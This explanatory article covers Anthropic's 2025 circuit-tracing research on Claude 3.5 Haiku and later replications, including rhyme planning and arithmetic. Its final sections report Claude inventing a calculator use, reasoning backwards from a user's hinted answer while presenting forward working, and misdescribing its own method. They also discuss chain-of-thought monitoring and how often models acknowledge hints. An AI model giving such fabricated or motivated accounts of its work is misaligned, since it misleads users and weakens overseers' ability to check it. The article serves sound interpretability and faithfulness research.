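# Will Douglas Heaven on Anthropic's 2025 work tracing the inner workings of language models

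## Heaven's March 2025 article and how circuit tracing works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next. It writes its answers one token (a word, word fragment or character) at a time. Its developers choose the network's design and the training text, but they do not write the rules the finished model uses to choose each token. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts well, and any strategies it learns are stored somewhere in those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify these strategies by examining a model's internal computations.

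On 27 March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two papers on the inner workings of language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for following a model's computation from the prompt to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's article about the work the same day, under the headline "Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model".

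Heaven is MIT Technology Review's senior editor for AI. His biography there lists a PhD in computer science from Imperial College London and an earlier post as chief technology editor of New Scientist, and the SXSW London festival also lists a master's degree in philosophy. He argues in the article that LLMs are "even stranger than we thought" because of the methods the researchers found Claude using. Claude settles on a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, does sums by a different method from the one it describes, and declines to answer questions unless something switches that default off. Heaven thinks such findings matter because they can expose the models' weaknesses, help settle disputes about what the models can and cannot do, and show how far people should trust them.

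In a 2026 interview for The Algorithm, the magazine's AI newsletter, Heaven said that "LLMs are just math", though math so vast that nobody can make sense of it without special tools. "Strange" here therefore does not mean mysterious in principle. He also said he dislikes brain-like terms for what the models do because they suggest human abilities the models may lack, but he granted that nobody has a good alternative vocabulary.

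Heaven's main source in the 2025 article is Joshua Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic and the corresponding author of both papers, so he is describing his own team's results. Heaven also asked two outside researchers about the work. Jack Merullo of Brown University called it a step forward in methods. Eden Biran of Tel Aviv University took it as a sign that circuits, the internal pathways the method is designed to find, can be found in large models as well as small ones. Both were judging the method, so their endorsements don't settle whether Anthropic has interpreted any particular circuit correctly.

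### Circuits and features before 2025

Heaven's article makes clear that circuit tracing is not new. His example is a circuit that Merullo and his co-authors had analysed the year before in GPT-2, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019. He most likely means *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which Merullo and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in May 2024. The paper starts from a circuit that other researchers had found in the smallest version of GPT-2. This circuit consists of 26 attention heads, parts of the network that move information between words, and it works out who receives something. If John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the circuit supplies "Mary".

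A common complaint about this kind of research was that each circuit explains only one task. Merullo and colleagues responded with evidence that what they learned from the GPT-2 circuit carried over to other tasks. The complaint applies more strongly to Anthropic's method, which produces a separate explanation for every prompt.

Circuit tracing also built on Anthropic's own earlier work. In 2024 the company reported that its researchers had extracted millions of features from the middle layer of an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature, which Heaven calls a "component", is a pattern of internal activity that tends to stand for one concept. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model was reading about it in English, Japanese or Russian or processing a picture of it. When the researchers turned this feature up and asked the model about its physical form, it answered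 that it was the bridge. The experiment showed that the feature influenced the model's behaviour, whereas observation alone could have shown only a correlation. But as Anthropic acknowledged at the time, a list of features does not explain how the model uses them. To explain that, the researchers still had to find the circuits.

### From neurons to a graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the usual design for an LLM, and has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, are banks of artificial neurons that process the information at each position separately. Anthropic can record all of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, but they mean little individually because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly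 to superposition, in which a model that has more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept across many neurons.

Their remedy is to train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the MLP layers with more readable parts. Those parts are the features, and the version for Haiku has 30 million of them. Each feature reads the state of the model at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. At layer 3, for example, the transcoder's estimate of what the MLP would produce is

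ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations at the first three layers and each D is a table of learned weights. Training pushes the estimate towards the true output and, through a second penalty, keeps most features silent at any moment. For Haiku an average of 235 features out of the 30 million are active on each token, few enough for a person to begin reading.

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to keep the explanations short. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a single idea tends to reappear in layer after layer as a chain of near-identical features. In one comparison, the average path from prompt to output took 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does build up an idea gradually, the cross-layer transcoder hides that process.

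The researchers replace the MLP neurons with the transcoder's features to build what they call the replacement model, a rough copy of the original. For Haiku, the features reproduce the true activations with a normalised error of about 22 percent, and errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones.

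So for each prompt, the researchers build a corrected copy. They run the original model, measure what the features failed to reproduce at each point, and add the difference back in as "error nodes". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and hold them fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The error nodes can't be interpreted; they only mark where something happened that the features don't explain. And because the attention patterns are copied, the researchers can see what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

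With attention frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of these influences. The researchers can therefore start from the token the model produced, list the features that contributed to it, list what contributed to those, and continue back to the words of the prompt. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.

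Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning algorithm discards the parts that have little influence on the output. At its usual setting, it removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes, which researchers interpret largely by hand. They label each feature by reading the passages of text in which it is active, then group features that play the same part. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms. The model was completing an acronym, so only the initial D mattered, and the researchers treated the three as one. This was a sensible judgement, and the clean diagrams that readers see contain many like it.

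### Testing the graph on the original model

Because the graph describes the copy, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses about Claude. They test these by turning groups of features up or down in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude correctly answers "Austin", and the graph shows an intermediate "Texas" step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". That would be hard to explain if Claude had simply memorised the sentence about Dallas.

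Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring these effects, which removes one way of fooling themselves. Some of the confirmations are still weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers clamp the model's activations up to a chosen layer, and any direct effect on features before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answer.

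People from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

One of the simpler case studies shows all the steps together. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, to be completed with the opposite of "small". They wanted to know whether the model has a separate mechanism for each language or one for all three.

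The three graphs looked very similar. Features for small size became active on the word "small", "petit" or "小". Features for antonyms became active at the end of the prompt and combined with the size features to promote features for saying something large. Other features detected the language of the text, partly from its opening quotation mark, and pushed the output towards the right word in that language.

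Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to the answer to survive pruning in all three graphs. Claude therefore draws on much the same concepts in each language, but relies on some of them more in one language than in another.

The interventions are stronger evidence than the counts. Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed the antonym features and put in synonym features from an English prompt. Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. Next they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from English, and Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Finally they replaced the features that register the language, and Claude gave the same answer in the new language. If each language had its own machinery, features from English should not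 work inside a French or Chinese sentence. The synonym experiment did require amplifying the new features, however. The switch took effect only at about four times their natural strength, and the researchers used six times.

Copying the attention patterns also limits what the graph can show in this example. The antonym features appear to have an important part of their effect by changing where the model attends, and the graph leaves that out. Lindsey and colleagues drew the link as a dotted line and described the case as a kind of counterexample to their own method.

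To check that the sharing was not limited to one sentence, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was low in the model's first and last layers and higher in the middle. It also grew with model size. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of both papers, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

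Heaven writes that Claude first works out the answer with language-neutral components and then picks a language to give it in. This describes the middle of the process well, but the order is less clear-cut than he suggests, because the features that register the language are already active in the first few layers and run in parallel with the rest. The choice of language also favors English, since Lindsey and colleagues found that the shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words than to their French or Chinese counterparts. The English quotation-mark features work mostly by suppressing other features that would have held the English word back.

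Other researchers had already disagreed about whether multilingual models work internally in English. Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position, that the concepts are "genuinely multilingual" but English is the default output. Neither Anthropic's summary, which describes a universal "language of thought", nor Heaven's article mentions this default. It matters to anyone using Claude in another language, because an answer in French or Chinese depends more heavily on extra language-specific features to steer the shared concept to the right word.

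## Whether Claude plans its rhymes

One of the findings Heaven thought strangest concerns a couplet. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Heaven, Claude had already picked "rabbit" when it was processing "grab it", and then wrote a line that would end with that word. He pointed out that this goes against the common assumption that LLMs work one word at a time. Batson told him the result had amazed him. Merullo also liked the result and said researchers had previously had only small pieces of evidence that models can plan ahead.

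Anthropic set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues expected it to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then finding a last word that both rhymes and makes sense. This would be a natural method for a network that learns by predicting the next token. Planning and improvising could produce the same couplet, so the poem alone is not enough to determine which method Claude used.

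### The carrot and the rabbit

The researchers started from the word "rabbit" and traced its causes backwards. They found features for the rhyming sound on "it", the last word of the first line. These activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The candidate features then fed into others that promote saying "rabbit" at the end of the line. The line break can affect a much later word because attention layers at every later position can read what the model computed there.

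To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they injected a feature for "green", Claude wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They had found the "green" feature in a separate poem. It is a fairly ordinary feature, active on the word "green" in many kinds of text and even on misspellings. Lindsey and colleagues call it a planning feature because of where it is active and what it does there. Claude does not seem to have a special kind of feature for plans.

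The researchers then tried the same intervention at one token after another, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and boosting "green". The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The most telling result comes from the middle of the line, where the researchers made a separate graph for the word "like". They found that the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons that tend to be active before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude switched to wording that leads naturally to "habit". A model that improvised its rhymes would not be expected to change its earlier wording in this way, since it would not yet have chosen a last word.

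Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." One line they list as a success ends in "hare". They may have counted generously, but the line suggests that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

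The 70 percent figure measures how often Claude rhymes with a word the researchers inserted, not how often it plans without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some of these features, or that Claude may not always plan.

Heaven's account needs one small correction. The features active at "grab it" represent the rhyming sound, and the candidate words appear at the line break just after it. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* also places the start of the planning there. Much of the later research depends on this one-token difference. Claude still outputs one token at a time, planning ahead only in its internal computation, rather than composing the whole line first.

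### What counts as a plan

Lindsey and colleagues give three reasons for calling this planning. Claude has more than one candidate rhyme word active, so it is doing more than predicting its own next words. Pushing it towards a different candidate changes what it writes. It also works backwards from the rhyme word, choosing earlier words that suit it.

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still object to calling this planning. Training rewards a model for predicting well at every position, including the end of the next line. In rhyming text, a network that brings up likely rhymes at the line break will predict later words better, so training will strengthen that association as it would any other. Words such as "like" then become more probable because they often occur near "rabbit". On this reading, Claude has learned a useful correlation between the end of one line and the contents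 of the next, and has no goal.

This is a good account of how the mechanism could have arisen, and it is compatible with the experiment. A learned association can still function as a plan. Researchers can test whether the model represents a future word early and whether that representation affects the words in between.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). Being able to read a future word off a model's activations is not enough, because a model that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6 would be easy to predict many steps ahead without planning.

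Their other example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin". But the word "is" would have come next whatever the capital was called, so the model did not choose it by working backwards from "Austin". By this standard, the result for "like" matters more than the result for "rabbit".

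Critics of LLMs' ability to plan in general make the broader objection that a system that spends the same amount of computation on every token cannot be reasoning in any principled way. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reply in *What's the plan?* that a model could still manage simple, heuristic planning. People are often bad at planning projects, yet they plan ahead when they speak, and finding a rhyme takes little foresight.

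### Rhyme planning in open models

Outsiders cannot look inside Claude, so they have tested models whose parameters are public. Maar and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. They did without transcoders. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", they recorded the model's activations at the end of many first lines and computed a steering vector:

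steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ain" lines − average activation for "-ick" lines)

They added this vector at a single token and let the model write the next line. Adding it at the last word of the first line switched the rhyme in every model, generally about as reliably as the model rhymed without steering.

This alone doesn't show whether the model plans or improvises. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so altering the model's representation of that word is a little like editing the prompt. An improvising model could refer back to the altered word when it reached the end of its own line and rhyme with it.

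Maar and colleagues therefore added a test of whether models work backwards from the rhyme. They took a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the entire first line, and had the model fill the gap. If the model had planned the line around its rhyme, the remaining words should still lead to it. All the models recovered the original rhyme more often than chance, and they recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering at close to the normal rate. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters, though weaker in small ones.

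Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in five Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. They are not wholly independent of the original work, since Ameisen works at Anthropic and was a core contributor to the Claude study, and Hanna did the research through a fellowship programme at the company. They first gave the models a much easier task, completing "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To get "an" right, a model has to anticipate "accountant". Only the largest model did this consistently. Its features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing such features made "an" less likely.

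With couplets, by contrast, the largest model showed little sign of a plan when it began most second lines, though it rhymed about 60 percent of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that register the approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. This is close to the improvisation that Anthropic had expected to find in Claude.

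When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, and the words in between changed too. But the changed words did not help, because under the same steering the models were just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original wording. They conclude that the models plan forward but show no strong backward planning. The exceptions were short phrases. Some circuits contained a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night", which looks like planning a few words ahead.

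The two teams drew different conclusions, but their results may be compatible, since both would fit models that prepare for a rhyme shortly before they reach it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before testing whether the second one led to its rhyme, so even a slight effect of the wording would show. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small effect. Maar and colleagues also found, in the one Gemma model they examined closely, that the attention heads carrying the rhyme mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Claude's plan, by contrast, was in place before the line began.

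### The line break

Other models may not all use the line break as Claude does. Maar and colleagues also tried steering there, and found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They began with probes, simple classifiers that predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations. The probes often succeeded at the line break, where the signal was generally clearer in larger models. Ma and Rui argue that a plan is only one possible explanation for this signal. If the model attends strongly from the line break to the word before it, information about the rhyme will accumulate at the line break whether or not the model ever uses it.

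To find out, they took pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the model's internal state at the line break from one prompt into the other. If the model relied on that state, the second line should rhyme with the word in the prompt it was copied from. When Ma and Rui copied every layer at once, this happened in 67 percent of samples for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. No other model got above 7 percent. Most of the others changed their rhyme when the researchers copied the state at the rhyming word instead, so these models evidently used that word rather than what was stored at the line break.

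In the Gemma model, Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing the output of those five heads produced about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best single layer. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model normally uses this information or responds to it only when someone inserts it. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's "green" experiment, but less to the suppression of "rabbit", because that feature was active before the researchers intervened.

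In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) reports the most thorough negative result. He tested four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, injecting features at the line break and having the models write 8,640 whole lines. In one set-up, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the end rhyme stayed the same. When the injected word was "around", a typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", in which "out" still rhymed with the original poem.

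Jacopin selected his features by the words they directly promote, whereas Anthropic found its features by tracing back from a finished line. His method could have missed a feature that represents a word without immediately pushing the model to say it. So he also copied the model's entire state at the line break from one poem to another with a different rhyme, which doesn't require selecting features. The line took the rhyme of the first poem in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that chance could easily produce. He ran this test on only one model, and he calls his overall result a boundary condition rather than a refutation.

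Anthropic found that steering worked at only one position. The same was true in Jacopin's models, where that position was right before the rhyming word, and many of the random features he used as controls had their greatest effect there too. An effect at a single position is therefore weak evidence of planning. The important fact about Claude is that the position came several words before the rhyme. Jacopin also points out that Anthropic gave no figure for how strongly it steered, while the best strength in his own set-ups varied by a factor of 25.

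These studies all tested other models, so they don't contradict the result for Claude, but they do make it harder to generalise. Size helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed no effect at the line break and a Gemma model with 9 billion did. Claude's couplet is a good counterexample to the idea that LLMs never look beyond the next word, but it is weak support for any claim that LLMs in general write poetry this way.

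### Mental words for a mechanism

In March 2025 Batson hoped this sort of research would make analogies unnecessary. He expected that if people could see the steps a model takes, they would not have to argue over whether it was "really" thinking or planning, but the argument has continued.

In July 2026 James O'Donnell interviewed Heaven for The Algorithm after Anthropic reported finding words inside Claude that influence its answers without appearing in them. Heaven said that brain-like language suggests abilities that models may lack and can lead people to make unwarranted assumptions about how the models will behave. He added that it is tied to strong ideological positions about what the technology is and what it will become. But he could see why people use "think" and "understand", which he called "convenient shorthand".

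Anthropic had compared its new finding to a theory of how the brain handles conscious thoughts, and O'Donnell asked the company how seriously to take the comparison. It replied that such analogies had helped it design experiments and had led to predictions that turned out to be true, though it did not claim a perfect match between models and brains. This is a reasonable defence of using analogies in research, and the rhyme experiment supports it. The researchers first guessed that Claude improvised its rhymes, and they were wrong. Because they were then thinking in terms of a plan, they checked whether "rabbit" also influenced "like", and found that it did. Readers who see the word "plan" in a headline, without the criteria for it, cannot test their understanding of the word in this way.

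Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht make a more hostile case in The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* (2026). They accuse interpretability researchers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a real thing. They compare this to the history of IQ, in which early psychometricians used a statistical technique called factor analysis to reduce many test scores to one number, named it general intelligence, and then used it to explain the scores. But almost any collection of data will yield such a factor, including one about oak trees and boat speeds. They regard the tools that extract features from LLMs as a modern form of factor analysis, and they distrust the labels, which another LLM often writes. In one case they cite, the label on the word "In" describes a space followed by a capital "T" or "D".

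The Ideas Letter's critics mainly target Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature of 2024 and do not discuss the rhymes. The rhyme experiment avoids some of their criticisms. Lindsey and colleagues worked out what the features meant largely by hand, and they changed the features and observed the effects, which the psychometricians could not do with general intelligence. The critics would not find this decisive, since they describe the Golden Gate experiment as a foothold for controlling a model's behaviour rather than a real interpretation of it. They have a point about the interpretation. The interventions show that a pattern of activity connected with rabbits helped to shape the line. Calling that pattern Claude's plan assumes there is a planner, which no experiment on the couplet tested for.

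In a January 2026 feature for MIT Technology Review, Heaven described another Anthropic experiment that makes it harder to believe that Claude has a single planner. Claude answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The researchers found that it used different mechanisms for the true claim and the false one, rather than checking both against the same knowledge of bananas. One part of the model supplies the fact that bananas are yellow, and another supplies the judgement that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that names pizza as the best food on one page and pasta on another, since nobody would ask what such a book really thinks.

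The comparison is imperfect, because the pages of a book do not affect one another, whereas the features at Claude's line break affect the words that follow. But it is still a reason not to assume that what one part of the model represents is available to the rest. A poet who had chosen "rabbit" in advance could normally tell you so, but the rhyme experiment gives no reason to think that Claude could.

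## How Claude adds 36 and 59, and why its explanation is wrong

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and compared its reply with what they had found inside the model. Claude gets the sum right without writing out any steps. The attribution graph showed that it calculated the answer rather than remembering it from its training text.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude works on the size of the answer and on its last digit in parallel. For the size, features for numbers of roughly the right magnitude feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature feeds into one for sums near 92. For the last digit, other features respond to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. They activate a feature for that pair of endings, which promotes sums ending in 5. Claude answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest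 to 92.

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to fall within five of the correct sum. The interventions mostly fit this account. When the researchers suppressed the 6-and-9 feature, Claude's answer became uncertain over a range of about five numbers. When they suppressed the features for the ending 6, Claude confidently answered 98, which keeps the right tens digit and takes its last digit from 9 + 9. But the account doesn't fully explain why suppressing the features for the ending 9 produced 91, since the same logic would give 92.

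The researchers ran Claude on 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign to find out what it responds to. They plotted the results on a square, with one number along each side. A feature for the size of the total appears as a diagonal band, because sums with the same total, such as 30 + 62 and 50 + 42, lie on the same diagonal. A feature for a pair of last digits appears as a grid of dots spaced ten apart. Researchers in this field usually label features based on a sample of passages, but these plots cover every sum in the range.

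The table of one-digit sums has a mathematical purpose. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose that a single feature had to detect every pair of digits that makes 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the same four contributions also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

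If both totals on the left are high, at least one on the right must be high too, and the feature will wrongly respond to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. So the model can't get from the digits to their sum in one step. It needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, which amount to a memorised table.

The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that contains no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of 38 or 39 minutes had begun at minute 6 and Claude had to predict the minute it ended. In a list of academic references, it helped Claude predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. These cases are good evidence that Claude has some general-purpose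 arithmetic and not just a store of sums, though the researchers could not explain how Claude recognises that a reference calls for addition.

Heaven reported that Claude's strategies for arithmetic are unlike those it would have met in its training data. That is fair of the method as a whole, but one part is familiar. Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people, like Claude, have memorised the table of one-digit sums. Claude's method is unusual because it combines the result from the table with an estimate instead of working through the columns from right to left.

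### A bag of heuristics or a clock

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar in smaller models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they examined individual neurons in four open models from the Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J families. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce correct answers. The researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, the combined effect of many such neurons produces the answer 158. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Anthropic's team adapted its plots from this work and reached broadly the same view of Claude.

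In February 2025, a month before Anthropic's papers appeared, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave what looks like the opposite answer. They studied GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, and argued that all three follow an algorithm called the Clock. In their account a model represents a number *a* partly by its size and partly by its position on several dials:

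*a*, cos(2π*a*/T), sin(2π*a*/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Together these values trace a helix. The model adds by turning the dials. On the ten-position dial, for example, it starts at 6, moves forward 9 and stops at 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by substituting their fitted helix for the model's real activations, and found that it carried most of the information the model used for addition. They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the model uses.

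Since the two teams worked on nearly the same models, they probably disagree more about how to describe the models than about the facts. A dial with ten positions and a table of endings give the same last digit, and whether a set of rules that reliably does this counts as an "algorithm" is partly a matter of taste. Some of Claude's features, such as those for sums that begin with a 9, don't fit the trigonometric description. But none of these accounts describes a model adding column by column and carrying.

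### Claude's own account

The researchers asked Claude for the answer to 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had worked it out. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. When the researchers traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as when the sum was given on its own, so Claude had not switched to the schoolbook method. Claude was right that 6 + 9 matters, but the carrying and the separate sum of the tens do not appear in the graph.

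Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its training text is full of people explaining addition, and learning to predict that text teaches a model to produce similar explanations. Nobody had written down the parallel method for Claude to imitate, so training had to produce it directly. If they are right, Claude has no insight into how it added the numbers and gives the explanation a person would probably give, so it isn't hiding what it did. This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers traced how Claude arrived at 95 but not how it arrived at its explanation. Anthropic writes in its summary that the mismatch "may" have this cause.

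Heaven concluded that LLMs are "not to be trusted". The example supports this for explanations but not for answers, since 95 is correct. Batson replied that people also invent reasons for what they did. This makes the finding less strange, but it makes Claude's explanation no more useful for checking its work. Researchers often study models by asking them to explain their behaviour, and Biran warned that relying only on a model's output is not enough.

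One sum is weak evidence for a general rule, though. Claude had already given its answer when the researchers asked for an explanation, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. But a model writes a chain of thought before or while it answers and can read back what it has written, so the chain of thought can be part of the calculation. Researchers have to check case by case whether it is.

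### Faithful and unfaithful working

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared one faithful example with two unfaithful ones. In the faithful example, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as a step in a larger problem. Its written reasoning used the square root of 64, and the graph contained features for that step. When the researchers had the user suggest various wrong answers, Claude sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always computed 8 for the square root of 64 and ended with the correct result.

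For the unfaithful examples, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the square root with the cosine of 23423, which Claude cannot work out directly. Without a hint, Claude gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph, although their method could have missed one. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a claim without caring whether it is true.

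When the user supplied a hint, Claude worked backwards from the suggested answer, though its written steps looked like ordinary reasoning from the problem to the answer. The problem required it to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. (The true value is about 0.76.) The graph showed features for the hinted 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 leading to 0.8, and when the researchers suppressed those features, Claude moved away from that number. When they changed the hint, Claude changed its working to arrive at the new target.

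The same model accurately reported its steps for a calculation it could do, but made them up for one it couldn't. This pattern is plausible and worrying, because people most need to see the working when a problem is hard. But three prompts can't establish it, and the researchers chose them with a clear guess about what they would find. They also couldn't explain why Claude used the hint, since that depends on attention patterns, which their method copies without explaining.

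### Catching models through their notes

Heaven's January 2026 feature gives evidence on the other side. It describes how researchers have caught models cheating by reading the notes the models wrote while working. In this method, called chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads the notes for signs of trouble. If a model sometimes writes that it is about to cheat, a monitor can catch it then, even if the notes leave out other things that influenced the model.

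To test how often a model's written working mentions what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its working mentions the hint. In January 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reported that ordinary models rarely mentioned such hints. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mentioned them more often, though the rate varied a good deal with the type of hint.

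Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 percent of the hints that had swayed it, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5 percent, followed by suggestions from a user or authority, the kind of hint given in the cosine problem, at 53.9 percent.

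Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. He takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hint's influence and then systematically suppress it. The figures don't require that reading, since a final answer is usually shorter than the notes and leaves out most of what they contain. But anyone who sees only the answer would miss many of the acknowledgements.

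These percentages depend on how faithfulness is measured. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three automatic classifiers to the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. A search for set phrases rated 74.4 percent of the cases faithful. The same search backed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4, used as a separate judge, gave 69.7 percent. When the hint was a suggestion from a user or authority, the panel's method gave 97.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 only 53.9 percent. Most of this difference comes from how strictly each classifier defines faithfulness. A model that mentions the professor's view but gives another reason for choosing C has acknowledged the hint in one sense, but has not stated that the hint decided its answer.

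The choice of classifier can change which model looks best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by one method and seventh by another. Comparing Chen and colleagues' 25 percent for Claude with Young's figures therefore doesn't show that Claude is less honest than the open models. All the methods do show that models sometimes leave out an influence that changed their answer.

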